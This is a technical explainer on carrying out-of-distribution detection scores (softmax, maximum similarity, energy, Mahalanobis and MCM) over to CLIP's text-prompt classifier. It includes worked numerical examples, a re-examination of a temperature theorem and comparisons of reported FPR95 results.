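# Adapting classifier out-of-distribution scores to CLIP: softmax, maximum-similarity, energy and Mahalanobis scores

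## From a trained classification layer to text prompts

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising images that belong to none of a classifier's classes. On its own, a classifier always picks the best match from a closed list, however poor that match is. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, give the example of a list containing headphone, cat, flamingo and butterfly, where a photograph of any other bird still receives one of those four labels. An OOD detector computes an extra score for each image and uses it to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer. The response to a rejection depends on the application. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, mention calling in a person, steering towards a safe state, or giving no answer.

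The word "distribution" comes from work on networks trained on a single labelled dataset, where an in-distribution (ID) image was one from the same source as the training images. This definition does not work for CLIP, the image-and-text model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, because CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images and few everyday objects are new to it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the terms by the task alone. An image is ID if it belongs to one of the classes the user has named, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none, whatever CLIP saw in pre-training. For example, a photograph of a wolf is OOD for a list of dog breeds but becomes ID if the user adds "wolf" to the list.

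### The decision rule, FPR95 and AUROC

For every score S, the detector accepts image x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. A higher score means the image is more likely to be ID. Researchers usually set λ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. FPR95, the false positive rate at that threshold, is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts, so lower is better.

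Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 10 OOD images. Ten of the ID images score 0.9, nine score 0.6 and one scores 0.3. Two of the OOD images score 0.7 and eight score 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, which is 95%. It also accepts two of the 10 OOD images, so FPR95 is 20%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image, so random guessing gives 50%. The example has 20 ID images and 10 OOD images, which make 200 pairs. All 20 ID images score above the eight OOD images at 0.2, which accounts for 160 pairs. Only the ten ID images at 0.9 score above the two OOD images at 0.7, which adds 20. The AUROC is therefore 180/200, or 90%.

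AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If the lowest-scoring ID image and one of the ID images at 0.6 both drop to 0.1, AUROC falls only from 90% to 82%. But the threshold must now fall to 0.1 to keep 19 ID images, which admits every OOD image and raises FPR95 from 20% to 100%. FPR95 in effect depends on the ID images that a score ranks lowest, and a score that does badly on one difficult group of ID images can still have a good AUROC.

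Both measures also rely on the OOD test images being OOD, which they often aren't. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Excluding unclear cases, they found an object from an ImageNet-1k class in 59.5% of the images from Places, 25.6% of those from Textures and 2.5% of the plant images from iNaturalist. A perfect detector would accept those images as in-distribution, and each one would count as an error in FPR95.

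### The ordinary classifier and its four scores

An ordinary image classifier has two parts. A deep network turns the image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector f(x). A final layer then holds a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class c, and computes one number per class, the logit:

z_c = w_c · f(x) + b_c

The softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

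Training on labelled images minimises the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Each step raises the correct logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its class's current probability. Nothing caps the logits, and widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss a little.

The oldest of the four scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), max_c p_c. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* because correctly classified images tend to get a higher top probability than misclassified or OOD ones. The MSP is a poor measure of confidence. Their handwritten-digit classifier, for example, gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. But the score still ranked images usefully, with an AUROC of 91% when the ID images came from CIFAR-100, a set of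 small photographs in 100 classes, and the OOD images were photographs of scenes.

The maximum logit, or MaxLogit, is max_c z_c. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for tasks with hundreds of classes, where similar classes split the softmax probability between them, so even a familiar image gets a low MSP. On a network trained to classify 365 kinds of scene, MaxLogit raised mean AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from synthetic blobs and textures; on photographs of unseen kinds of scene, AUROC rose from 61% to 64%.

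The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. With the sign that makes higher mean ID, it is

T · log Σ_c exp(z_c / T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1. It behaves like a smooth version of the maximum logit in which every class contributes something. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, it cut average FPR95 from 51.0% with MSP to 33.0%, while average AUROC rose by only one point.

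The motive for the energy score is an identity that matters a good deal later on. At T = 1,

log MSP = MaxLogit − energy score

so adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes MaxLogit and energy but leaves MSP where it was. Liu and colleagues show a pair of images, one ID and one OOD, with nearly equal MSP (1.0 and 0.99) and clearly different energy scores (11.19 and 7.11). They argue further that cross-entropy training itself raises the energy score of ID images, since it pushes up the correct logit, which dominates the sum. That argument is looser than it looks. The cross-entropy, like MSP, does not change when all logits shift together, so the loss does not directly fix how high they sit. That ID images end up with higher logits is better regarded as an observed habit of trained networks than as something the loss guarantees.

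The Mahalanobis score leaves the logits aside. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the feature vectors of each class's training images to get a class mean μ_c, estimate one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and compute

max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with directions in which ID images vary a lot counting for less. The motive is that a softmax output can be confident about an image far from all the training data, as long as the image lies well to one side of a decision boundary, whereas a distance in feature space will be large. With CIFAR-10 as ID and photographed house numbers as OOD, this formula alone took FPR95 from 67.5% with MSP to 45.5%. The much-quoted strength of the method owes a lot to two additions,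 a small perturbation of the input and a weighted sum over several layers of the network, which together brought the figure down to 3.6%.

### CLIP's two encoders and its logit scale

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and has no final layer with one weight vector per class. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space, which has 512 dimensions in the widely used CLIP-B/16 model. CLIP then divides each vector by its length, so the inner product of an image embedding and a text embedding is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

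Training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns to tell true image-text pairs from false ones. Each step computes the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. For each image, a softmax over all 32,768 texts turns these similarities into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss falls as the probability of the matching text rises. The same loss is computed for each text over all the images, and the final loss is the average of the two.

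Unscaled cosine similarities would be useless in such a softmax. Even if an image had similarity 1 with its own text and −1 with all the others, its own text would get a probability of only about 0.02%, because a difference of 2 is too small to outweigh so many other texts. CLIP therefore multiplies all similarities by a learned number, the logit scale, before the softmax. *BiCLIP* (2026), a method for adapting CLIP to new image domains, writes this scale as e^s, where s is the learned parameter. In CLIP's training, the scale started at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. The scale CLIP uses for classification is about 100.

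The temperature τ is the reciprocal of the logit scale, so a logit scale of 100 is a temperature of 0.01. Lowering the temperature makes the softmax put more probability on the most similar class. If two classes differ by 0.01 in similarity, the better one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other at τ = 0.01, but only 1.01 times as probable at τ = 1. Papers sometimes confuse the two quantities. Ming and Li give CLIP's default temperature as 100 next to a formula that divides by the temperature. A temperature of 100 would make all classes almost equally probable, so the number is clearly the logit scale.

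### Building a classifier out of sentences

Suppose we want to tell dogs, cats, horses and frogs apart. We write one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns these sentences into four vectors, and we divide each vector by its length to get unit vectors t_1 to t_4. We only need to compute these once. For each image, we divide the image encoder's output vector by its length to get a unit vector v, then take the four inner products s_c = v · t_c. We multiply these by the logit scale, apply the softmax, and choose the most probable class.

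The inner product v · t_c replaces w_c · f(x). Radford and colleagues describe the result as a logistic regression with no bias and with inputs and weights of length one, and the text encoder as a network that generates this classifier's weights from a description of the classes.

| | Ordinary classifier | Text-prompt classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Image enters as | feature vector f(x), any length | image embedding v, length 1 |
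| Class enters as | trained weight vector w_c | text embedding t_c, length 1 |
| Bias | b_c | none |
| Logit | w_c · f(x) + b_c | 100 × (v · t_c) |
| Source of the class vectors | labelled images of the task's classes | a sentence containing the class name |

MSP, MaxLogit and energy can be applied to CLIP with almost no change to their formulas, because each is computed from logits and the text-prompt classifier also produces logits.

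However, the weights now depend on wording. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. A full sentence also resembles CLIP's training texts more closely than a single word does. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%, and averaging the embeddings of 80 sentences per class added another 3.5%. With such prompts, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This was about as good as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all of them. Methods that use only the names of the ID classes and no ID images are called zero-shot.

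### What changes in the move

The cosine similarities that CLIP uses as logits must lie between −1 and 1, and in practice they occupy only a small part of that range. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that similarities between images and class prompts nearly always fall between 0.1 and 0.3. *Bayesian Fields* (2025), a work on 3D mapping that uses CLIP to find objects relevant to a task, describes the same narrow range and concludes that similarities are good for comparing candidates but don't directly measure whether an image and a text belong together. It suggests that the range may be narrow because the embeddings occupy only a narrow cone of the space, or because of the training loss. Whatever the cause, a similarity of 0.25 is not a weak match in CLIP, and the scores of a right and a wrong class can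 differ by only a few hundredths.

Normalisation also discards the lengths of the vectors. In an ordinary classifier, the logit is the length of w_c times the length of f(x) times the cosine of the angle between them, plus the bias. A longer feature vector therefore scales all of an image's logits, apart from the bias, and this affects MaxLogit and energy. With CLIP's prompts, these scores depend only on the angles.

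Training an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy also pushes the task's own classes apart. Ming and colleagues make this their central contrast with CLIP, where an OOD image tends to have almost the same similarity with every class prompt, a pattern that cross-entropy on those classes would have penalised in training. CLIP's contrastive loss is a cross-entropy too, and its pre-training can be seen as a long series of made-up classification tasks, each with 32,768 classes and one image per class. But CLIP was never trained on a fixed list of classes. Most texts in a random batch have nothing to do with a given image, so the model can do well without learning to separate two breeds of terrier as sharply as a classifier trained on both breeds would have to.

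This undercuts the argument for the energy score in particular. Cross-entropy raises the logits of ID images by training on them. But CLIP's pre-training treated photographs of dogs and wolves alike, because the class list that makes one ID and the other OOD was chosen later. So if the energy score works with prompts, it must be for another reason.

A text embedding may also be an imperfect substitute for a trained weight vector. In *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove that the best possible class vectors for a set of labelled images are combinations of those images' own embeddings. Text embeddings generally have a component outside the space that the image embeddings span, so rewording the prompts cannot bring them closer to the optimum than a certain minimum distance. It is unclear whether this distance does harm. The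 component outside the image space adds nothing to a similarity with an image inside it, so it can matter only by shrinking some classes' similarities more than others'. And if the images are varied enough to span all 512 dimensions, the minimum distance in the theorem is zero. Radford and colleagues had earlier found a more direct sign that text embeddings fall short. On most of the datasets they tried, the text-prompt classifier was 10 to 25% less accurate than a linear classifier trained on labelled images with the same CLIP features.

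Finally, a CLIP classifier can be built from class names alone, without any ID images. MSP, MaxLogit and energy still work in this case because they need only logits, but the Mahalanobis score needs ID images to estimate its class means and covariance matrix. Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also requires ID images, which is easy to miss when a method is called "zero-shot". Benchmarks take the threshold from the ID test set, which is fine for comparing scores, but a user with only class names can rank images without having a principled way to choose a cutoff.

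### Three settings under one name

"MSP on CLIP" can mean quite different things, and so can "energy on CLIP". Three settings need separating.

Prompt-based scores use the similarities s_c between the image and the class sentences, so they need only class names. They include MSP at CLIP's own logit scale, maximum similarity, the energy score over the s_c, and Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). Maximum similarity is the largest s_c and ranks images exactly as MaxLogit does. MCM is the same softmax score as MSP at a much higher temperature.

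Linear-probe scores use a new classification layer, with its own weights and biases, trained on labelled ID images on top of CLIP's frozen image features. They do not use the text encoder. The original formulas apply unchanged because, as in an ordinary classifier, the logits are unbounded and the layer is trained with cross-entropy on the task's own classes.

Scores fitted to image features use neither prompts nor logits. The main one, the Mahalanobis score, needs labelled ID images, but only to estimate means and a covariance matrix, with no gradient training. The features can be normalised first, but Ming and colleagues left them unnormalised, arguing that a Gaussian distribution does not fit points that all lie on a sphere.

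A score's name is a poor guide to whether it uses a trained classification layer or text prompts. In their ImageNet-1k comparison, Ming and colleagues list MCM, which is computed from prompts, beside MSP and energy scores computed from a linear probe on CLIP's image encoder. A year later, Ming and Li used "MSP" for the prompt score at CLIP's default scale. Comparing the two papers' MSP figures therefore means comparing a detector trained on labelled ImageNet photographs with one that may have seen none. Even within the ImageNet-1k comparison, MCM and MSP differ in temperature, the source of the class vectors and the use of labelled data, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to any one of these. Some methods combine the two settings. Prompt learning, for instance, keeps the cosine similarities but tunes the wording of the prompts, as adjustable vectors, on a few labelled images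 per class, so its scores still use prompts but are no longer zero-shot.

### A four-image example

An example with four classes helps to distinguish the scores. Each row below gives one image's similarity to each of the four class prompts. The similarities are made up, but all lie in the range that CLIP typically produces.

| Image | Status | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
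| A | ID | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B | ID | 0.30 | 0.295 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | OOD | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | OOD | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A good score would rank images A and B above C and D. Image A matches one class much better than the rest. Image B belongs to class 1 but matches class 2 almost equally well, because the two classes look alike, as two terrier breeds might. Image C shows something outside the list that is moderately close to all four classes. Image D is far from all four, but clearly closer to class 1 than to the others.

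A row can be described by its level and sharpness, two words that appear in the title of *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026). Level is how high an image's similarities are in absolute terms, and sharpness is how far the highest one is above their average. Image C has a level much like that of the ID images, so only its lack of sharpness distinguishes it from them. Image D is about as sharp as B, but its low level marks it as OOD.

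## Softmax scores and the choice of temperature

MSP and MCM are the same formula at two temperatures. For an image whose similarities to the K class prompts are s_1 to s_K, the softmax score at temperature τ is

S_τ(x) = max_c exp(s_c / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

MSP on CLIP is this score at τ = 0.01, CLIP's own temperature. MCM, which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the same score with a default of τ = 1. They describe it as a measure of how close an image lies to the nearest "concept prototype", which is the embedding of a class prompt. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls the two computations equivalent and analyses only one. The formulas differ only in temperature, but the two scores can give very different results.

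Changing the temperature never changes which class scores highest for a given image, so it is convenient for calibration, which aims to match a model's confidence to its accuracy without changing its predictions. OOD detection instead compares scores across images, and temperature can change their ranking when there are three or more classes. One image can score above another at τ = 0.01 and below it at τ = 1. With only two classes, the ranking is the same at every temperature because a larger gap between the two similarities always gives a higher score.

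Confusion about scale can lead someone to compute the wrong score. The "100" in Ming and Li is the logit scale, and reading it as a temperature gives a score that behaves like MCM instead of MSP. It is just as easy to get MSP instead of MCM by applying a softmax at temperature 1 to CLIP's logits, which already include the factor of 100.

### The four images at three temperatures

The four-image example shows what the temperature does. The last column gives the highest similarity minus the average of all four.

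| Image | Status | MSP (τ = 0.01) | τ = 0.1 | MCM (τ = 1) | Maximum minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 0.999 | 0.442 | 0.2666 | 0.065 |
| B | ID | 0.62 | 0.372 | 0.2628 | 0.051 |
| C | OOD | 0.71 | 0.289 | 0.2538 | 0.015 |
| D | OOD | 0.996 | 0.393 | 0.2627 | 0.050 |

MSP puts image B last, although B has the highest similarity in the whole example. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the formula by the largest term:

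S_τ(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−gap_j / τ))

The sum runs over all classes except the best one, and gap_j is how far class j's similarity falls below the best class's. At τ = 0.01, a class 0.005 behind adds 0.61 to the denominator, a class 0.02 behind adds 0.14, and a class 0.1 behind adds 0.00005. When the list of classes is short, MSP therefore depends almost entirely on the classes close behind the best one. Image B has one class very close behind, which lowers its MSP more than three moderately close classes lower image C's. Image D has no class close behind, so its MSP is 0.996 even though it matches no class well.

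At τ = 1, the same gaps of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1 add 0.995, 0.98 and 0.905. Every class now affects the score, roughly in proportion to its gap from the top class. Image B's score rises clearly above C's because of the two classes B does not resemble.

B barely overtakes D, however. It overtakes C at a temperature of about 0.014 but D only at about 0.6, and at τ = 1 the scores of B and D differ by 0.0001. If D's maximum similarity were 0.191 instead of 0.190, D would still be ahead.

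With a long class list, MSP can be low even when no class comes close to tying with the best one. Suppose that in a list of 1,000 classes, 900 trail the best one by 0.05 in similarity and none is closer. At τ = 0.01, each of the 900 adds only 0.0067 to the softmax denominator, compared with 1 for the best class, but together they add about 6, which lowers MSP to 0.14. A low MSP can therefore come from either one near-tie or many moderately similar classes.

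### MSP and MCM on real photographs

Ming and Li report both scores for the same CLIP-B/16 model without training on the ID classes. The table gives FPR95 averaged over four OOD sets: SUN and Places (scenes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants).

| ID classes | MSP | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars (car models) | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| Oxford-Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 28.0% | 3.0% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 14.1% | 3.0% |
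| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 17.9% | 15.3% |

As image B would suggest, the improvement is large on the three lists full of look-alike classes and small on Caltech-101, whose classes are more varied. A photograph of one car model also resembles several other models, so its MSP is low, and the threshold has to drop to keep 95% of the cars. At the thresholds that keep 95% of the cars, MSP accepts 33% of the iNaturalist plants and MCM accepts 0.1%. Few of those plants can resemble cars in CLIP's embeddings, so MSP's errors come mainly from the low scores of the cars.

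Ming and Li describe the MCM temperature as something to tune on each dataset, so part of the difference might come from tuning. Tuning probably does not explain most of it, because MCM also did better in a larger comparison that used fixed versions of both scores. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (July 2026), De la Jara and colleagues tested them on CLIP-B/16 with many different class lists. On the 200 bird species in CUB-200, FPR95 was 77% with MSP and 23% with MCM. It was 34% and 8% on Oxford-Pets, and 23% and 10% on Food-101. Averaged over 16 ID datasets, it was 63.7% with MSP and 55.8% with MCM. They did not remove OOD images that showed an ID class, so the absolute figures are less reliable than the differences.

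The higher temperature does not always help. In the same comparison, both scores accepted 98% of OOD images when the ID classes were land types in satellite images, and 97% when the ID images were quick line drawings. For clip art, MCM did slightly worse than MSP, accepting 85% of OOD images compared with 82%. These ID images don't match any one prompt much better than the others, and changing the temperature cannot create a difference that is missing from the similarities.

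### What a high temperature computes

Adding the same constant to all of an image's similarities leaves its MSP and MCM unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. For example, adding 0.09 to image D's similarities gives 0.28, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.21. These values are close to those of image A, an ID image, but their MSP and MCM are still the same as D's. Softmax scores therefore depend only on the differences between an image's similarities, not on their overall level.

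At a high temperature it is possible to say which differences count. When u is small, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u. If all the gaps are small compared with τ, the denominator becomes

Σ_j exp(−(s_max − s_j) / τ) ≈ K − Σ_j (s_max − s_j) / τ = K · (1 − (s_max − s̄) / τ)

where s_max is the highest similarity, s̄ is the average over all K classes, and the sums now include the best class, whose gap is zero. Taking the reciprocal, and using 1/(1 − u) ≈ 1 + u, gives

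S_τ(x) ≈ 1/K + (s_max − s̄) / (K · τ)

K and τ are the same for every image, so at a high temperature the score ranks images by s_max − s̄, the "maximum minus mean" column in the table above, also called the centred maximum. For image A, the approximation gives 0.25 + 0.065/4 = 0.2663, and the exact value is 0.2666. The approximation is accurate at τ = 1 because CLIP's similarities usually lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the gaps between them rarely exceed 0.2. At τ = 0.01 it fails because the same gaps are up to 20 times the temperature.

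De la Jara and colleagues state both the invariance to level and the high-temperature formula as Proposition 1. On their core benchmarks, replacing MCM with its approximation, the centred maximum, changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 percentage points. To rank images, one could therefore leave out the softmax and subtract the mean similarity from the maximum.

The subtraction has a simple geometric meaning. Each similarity is an inner product v · t_c between the image embedding and a prompt embedding, so

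s_max − s̄ = v · (t_max − t̄)

where t_max is the embedding of the best-matching prompt and t̄ is the average of all the prompt embeddings. MCM is thus very nearly a maximum similarity computed after removing whatever the prompts have in common. This includes the shared wording "a photo of a", and for a list of dog breeds it also includes most of what makes the prompts about dogs. An image that is close to the whole list gets no credit for that.

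The formula also explains why MCM scores are so small. Their minimum is 1/K, and they stay close to it. With 100 classes, an image whose highest similarity is 0.1 above its average similarity scores about 0.011, while one that matches all classes equally scores 0.010. The score therefore isn't a usable probability that the image belongs to the top class. Adding classes also lowers the minimum, so a threshold chosen for the old class list is no longer valid.

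Liang and colleagues used the same quantity to define a score, LogitGap, which is the average gap between the highest logit and each of the others. This equals K/(K − 1) times the centred maximum, so in its basic form LogitGap ranks images as MCM does at a very high temperature. They nevertheless prove a theorem in which LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than MCM's once τ exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 198 for 100 classes, and they add that LogitGap's advantage grows with the temperature. But the expansion implies that the two rankings converge as τ grows, so if both thresholds accept 95% of ID images, the difference in FPR95 must shrink towards zero.

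Their second step does change the ranking. It keeps only the N highest logits, on the grounds that the least similar classes add mostly noise. They choose N using at most 100 ID images and imitation OOD data made from those images. Dropping the lower logits brings back some of MSP's behaviour. With N = 2 in the four-image example, the score compares the highest logit only with the second-highest, and image B ranks last again. In tests by De la Jara and colleagues, LogitGap had a lower FPR95 than MCM on a 200-class subset of ImageNet (29.2% against 32.2%) but a higher one on CIFAR-10 (26.5% against 19.4%).

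### A theorem in favour of softmax

Ming and colleagues give a mathematical argument (Theorem 3.1) that softmax lowers the false positive rate compared with using the highest similarity directly.

The first is an assumption about OOD images. Let s_1 be an image's highest similarity and s_2 its second highest. For every OOD image, the average shortfall of the other classes behind s_2 must be less than some number δ. Formally,

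(1/(K − 1)) · Σ_j (s_2 − s_j) < δ

where the sum leaves out the top class. In words, below the best match, an OOD image's similarities are nearly flat. The motive is the observation that OOD images tend to match all the prompts about equally. The assumption does not limit s_1, and the theorem contains no assumption about ID images at all.

One detector accepts an image if its highest similarity exceeds λ_0, and the other accepts it if its softmax score exceeds λ. In practice, each threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images.

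The third ingredient is a lower limit on the temperature,

T = λ · (K − 1) · (λ_0 + δ − s_2) / (K · λ − 1)

For every τ above T, the theorem concludes, the softmax detector's false positive rate is no higher than that of the detector without softmax.

The proof shows that any OOD image accepted by the softmax detector would also get past the other one. Suppose the softmax score exceeds λ. Then Σ_j exp(−(s_1 − s_j)/τ) is less than 1/λ. Since exp(−u) is never below 1 − u, it follows that

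Σ_j (s_1 − s_j) > (K − 1/λ) · τ

So the image must have a large total gap. The total gap has two parts, the lead of the top class over the second, counted K − 1 times, and the shortfall of the other classes behind the second. By the assumption, the second part is less than (K − 1) · δ. Most of the gap must therefore come from the top class itself, and rearranging gives

s_1 > s_2 − δ + τ · (K − 1/λ) / (K − 1)

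When τ exceeds T, the right-hand side is larger than λ_0. The image's highest similarity therefore exceeds λ_0, so the detector without softmax accepts the image too.

To check that the condition holds in reality, Ming and colleagues read approximate values off plots for ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, with the iNaturalist plants as OOD images. They took λ_0 = 0.26, δ = 0.03, s_2 = 0.23 and λ = 0.011. With K = 100,

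T = 0.011 × 99 × 0.06 / 0.1 ≈ 0.65

Because MCM uses τ = 1, which is above 0.65, they conclude that it is provably better than no softmax on this task.

This conclusion is much more fragile than it appears. The recalculations that follow are not in their paper. The denominator K · λ − 1 is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a tiny error in λ has a big effect. With λ = 0.0105 instead of 0.011,

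T = 0.0105 × 99 × 0.06 / 0.05 ≈ 1.25

and τ = 1 no longer satisfies the condition. The break-even value is λ ≈ 0.0106. The check thus depends on the fourth decimal place of a number estimated from a plot.

The threshold λ also depends on τ, so T changes with the temperature, and a user cannot count on exceeding it by raising τ. Suppose the threshold sits at an image whose highest similarity is 0.1 above its mean. By the high-temperature formula, λ is then about 0.011 at τ = 1 and 0.0101 at τ = 10. Putting 0.0101 into the formula for T gives about 6, so the limit has risen almost tenfold along with the temperature. If the highest similarity is only 0.05 above the mean, T is about 1.25 at τ = 1 and about 12 at τ = 10, and the condition fails at both temperatures.

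Substituting the high-temperature formula for λ shows what is going on. The temperature nearly cancels, and the condition τ > T turns into

(K/(K − 1)) · g > λ_0 + δ − s_2

where g is the centred maximum that 95% of ID images exceed. With the values from the plots, the right-hand side is 0.06. So the theorem comes down to a requirement that ID images be sharp enough, and whether they are is a question for measurement.

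Finally, s_2 belongs to an individual image, while a false positive rate describes a whole population. The proof requires τ to exceed T for every relevant OOD image, including those with a low second-highest similarity. With the other values unchanged, an image with s_2 = 0.19 needs a temperature above 1.09. The assumption about δ must also hold for all OOD images, which a typical value of 0.03 doesn't guarantee. The images that the theorem doesn't cover are like image D, with low similarities throughout but one class clearly ahead. They are exactly the ones that a softmax score may accept and the highest similarity would reject.

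Softmax may still be better on ImageNet-100, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. MCM can have fewer false positives overall even if it accepts some images that the other detector rejects, but the numerical check does not prove that it does.

### Temperature on ImageNet-100 and iNaturalist

Ming and colleagues provide stronger, direct evidence by comparing the highest similarity without softmax to softmax scores at several temperatures on the same pair of datasets. Softmax with τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points. They report an FPR95 of 18.1% for MCM on this pair, so the FPR95 without softmax was about 41%. They also report similar performance for all temperatures between 0.5 and 100, including τ = 10.

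The high-temperature formula explains this plateau. Once τ is well above the gaps between similarities, raising it further moves all scores closer to 1/K without changing their order. This also explains the conflicting advice about tuning. Ming and Li recommend tuning the temperature on each dataset, but above about 0.5 there should be little to gain. Lower temperatures can change the ranking more, but choosing among them for OOD detection would require OOD examples, which a zero-shot user does not have. The usual calibration method doesn't solve this. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), a paper on CLIP calibration, describes it as choosing the temperature that gives the correct classes of labelled validation images the highest likelihood. The method needs labelled ID images, uses no OOD images, and aims for accurate confidence among the listed classes.

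Liang and colleagues examined the sorted logits of CLIP-B/16 for this pair and found that ID images had a higher top logit, while OOD images had higher logits for the classes ranked below it. They also observed that the average logit is often similar for ID and OOD images. If so, subtracting the average does little to separate the two groups. It probably helps mostly by removing variation within each group, since some photographs are closer than others to every prompt, whatever they show.

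The 22.6-point difference is unlikely to hold on every OOD set. Of the four that Ming and colleagues paired with ImageNet-100, the iNaturalist plants were the easiest for MCM, whose FPR95 was between 34% and 42% on the other three. The plants are still a comparatively clean test, because few of those images contain an ImageNet object.

### Does softmax help CLIP and hurt ordinary classifiers?

The energy score had beaten MSP on networks trained with cross-entropy, but Ming and colleagues argue from their results that for CLIP "the trend is the opposite". They attribute this to the difference in training. Cross-entropy training already pushes the classes apart, so applying softmax makes the output overconfident and gives both ID and OOD images scores near 1. CLIP's similarities are nearly uniform, so there is little risk of overconfidence, and softmax can "magnify" the small lead that ID images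 have.

The observation about uniform similarities is sound, but magnifying the differences between scores cannot explain the improvement, because FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the scores' order. At τ = 1 the softmax in fact shrinks these differences. In the four-image example, the centred maxima of A and C differ by 0.05, but their MCM scores differ by 0.013. According to the expansion, MCM improves on the highest similarity because it subtracts the image's average similarity, which changes the order.

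Comparing CLIP with ordinary classifiers also confounds the effect of the training loss with that of the temperature. MCM applies τ = 1 to unscaled similarities, which is equivalent to a temperature of 100 on CLIP's logits. The MSP score that performs badly on ordinary classifiers uses a temperature of 1 on their logits. The equivalent for CLIP is MSP at τ = 0.01, where softmax can also hurt performance. On Oxford-Pets, Ming and Li found an FPR95 of 28.0% with MSP and 0.07% with the highest similarity alone.

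A high temperature helps ordinary classifiers too. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that combines a softmax at high temperature with a small perturbation of the input image. In tests of temperature alone, on networks trained with cross-entropy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, detection improved as the temperature rose and levelled off above about 100. The paper explains this with the same kind of expansion, taken one step further. At a high temperature T, the score varies between images roughly in proportion to

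U_1 − U_2 / (2T)

where U_1 is the average gap between the highest logit and the others, and U_2 is the average squared gap. ID images tended to have a larger U_1, which raises their score. But among images with the same U_1, ID images also tended to have a larger U_2, which lowers it. The paper's example is a photograph of a dog, whose logit for "dog" is close to the one for "cat" and far above the one for "truck". Raising the temperature removes the penalty for such uneven gaps.

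Images B and D show the same effect with CLIP's similarities. Their average gaps are almost equal, at 0.068 and 0.067. But B has one tiny gap and two large ones, which makes its average squared gap about 50% larger than D's, so B moves ahead only when the temperature reaches about 0.6. The mechanism does not depend on whether the logits came from labelled images or from prompts.

The training loss may affect how useful the level of the logits is, but no softmax score can use that level. Suppose an ID image has a highest similarity of 0.24 and an average of 0.15, while an OOD image has 0.25 and 0.20. The highest similarity alone ranks the OOD image first. Subtracting each image's average corrects the order, giving 0.09 for the ID image and 0.05 for the OOD image. Now suppose the OOD image instead has a highest similarity of 0.18 and an average of 0.08. The highest similarity alone now ranks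 the ID image first, but MCM ranks the OOD image first because its highest similarity exceeds its average by 0.10, compared with 0.09 for the ID image, and MCM doesn't account for how weak the match was.

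## Maximum similarity and energy: scores without softmax normalisation

The simplest way to take account of how weak an image's best match is would be to leave out the softmax and use the highest similarity itself:

S_max(x) = max_c s_c

On CLIP, MaxLogit is 100 times the maximum-similarity score, so the two rank images identically. Ming and Li consider it an advantage that the maximum-similarity score has no temperature to choose. They also interpret the score geometrically, as a measure of the angle between the image embedding and the nearest class prompt.

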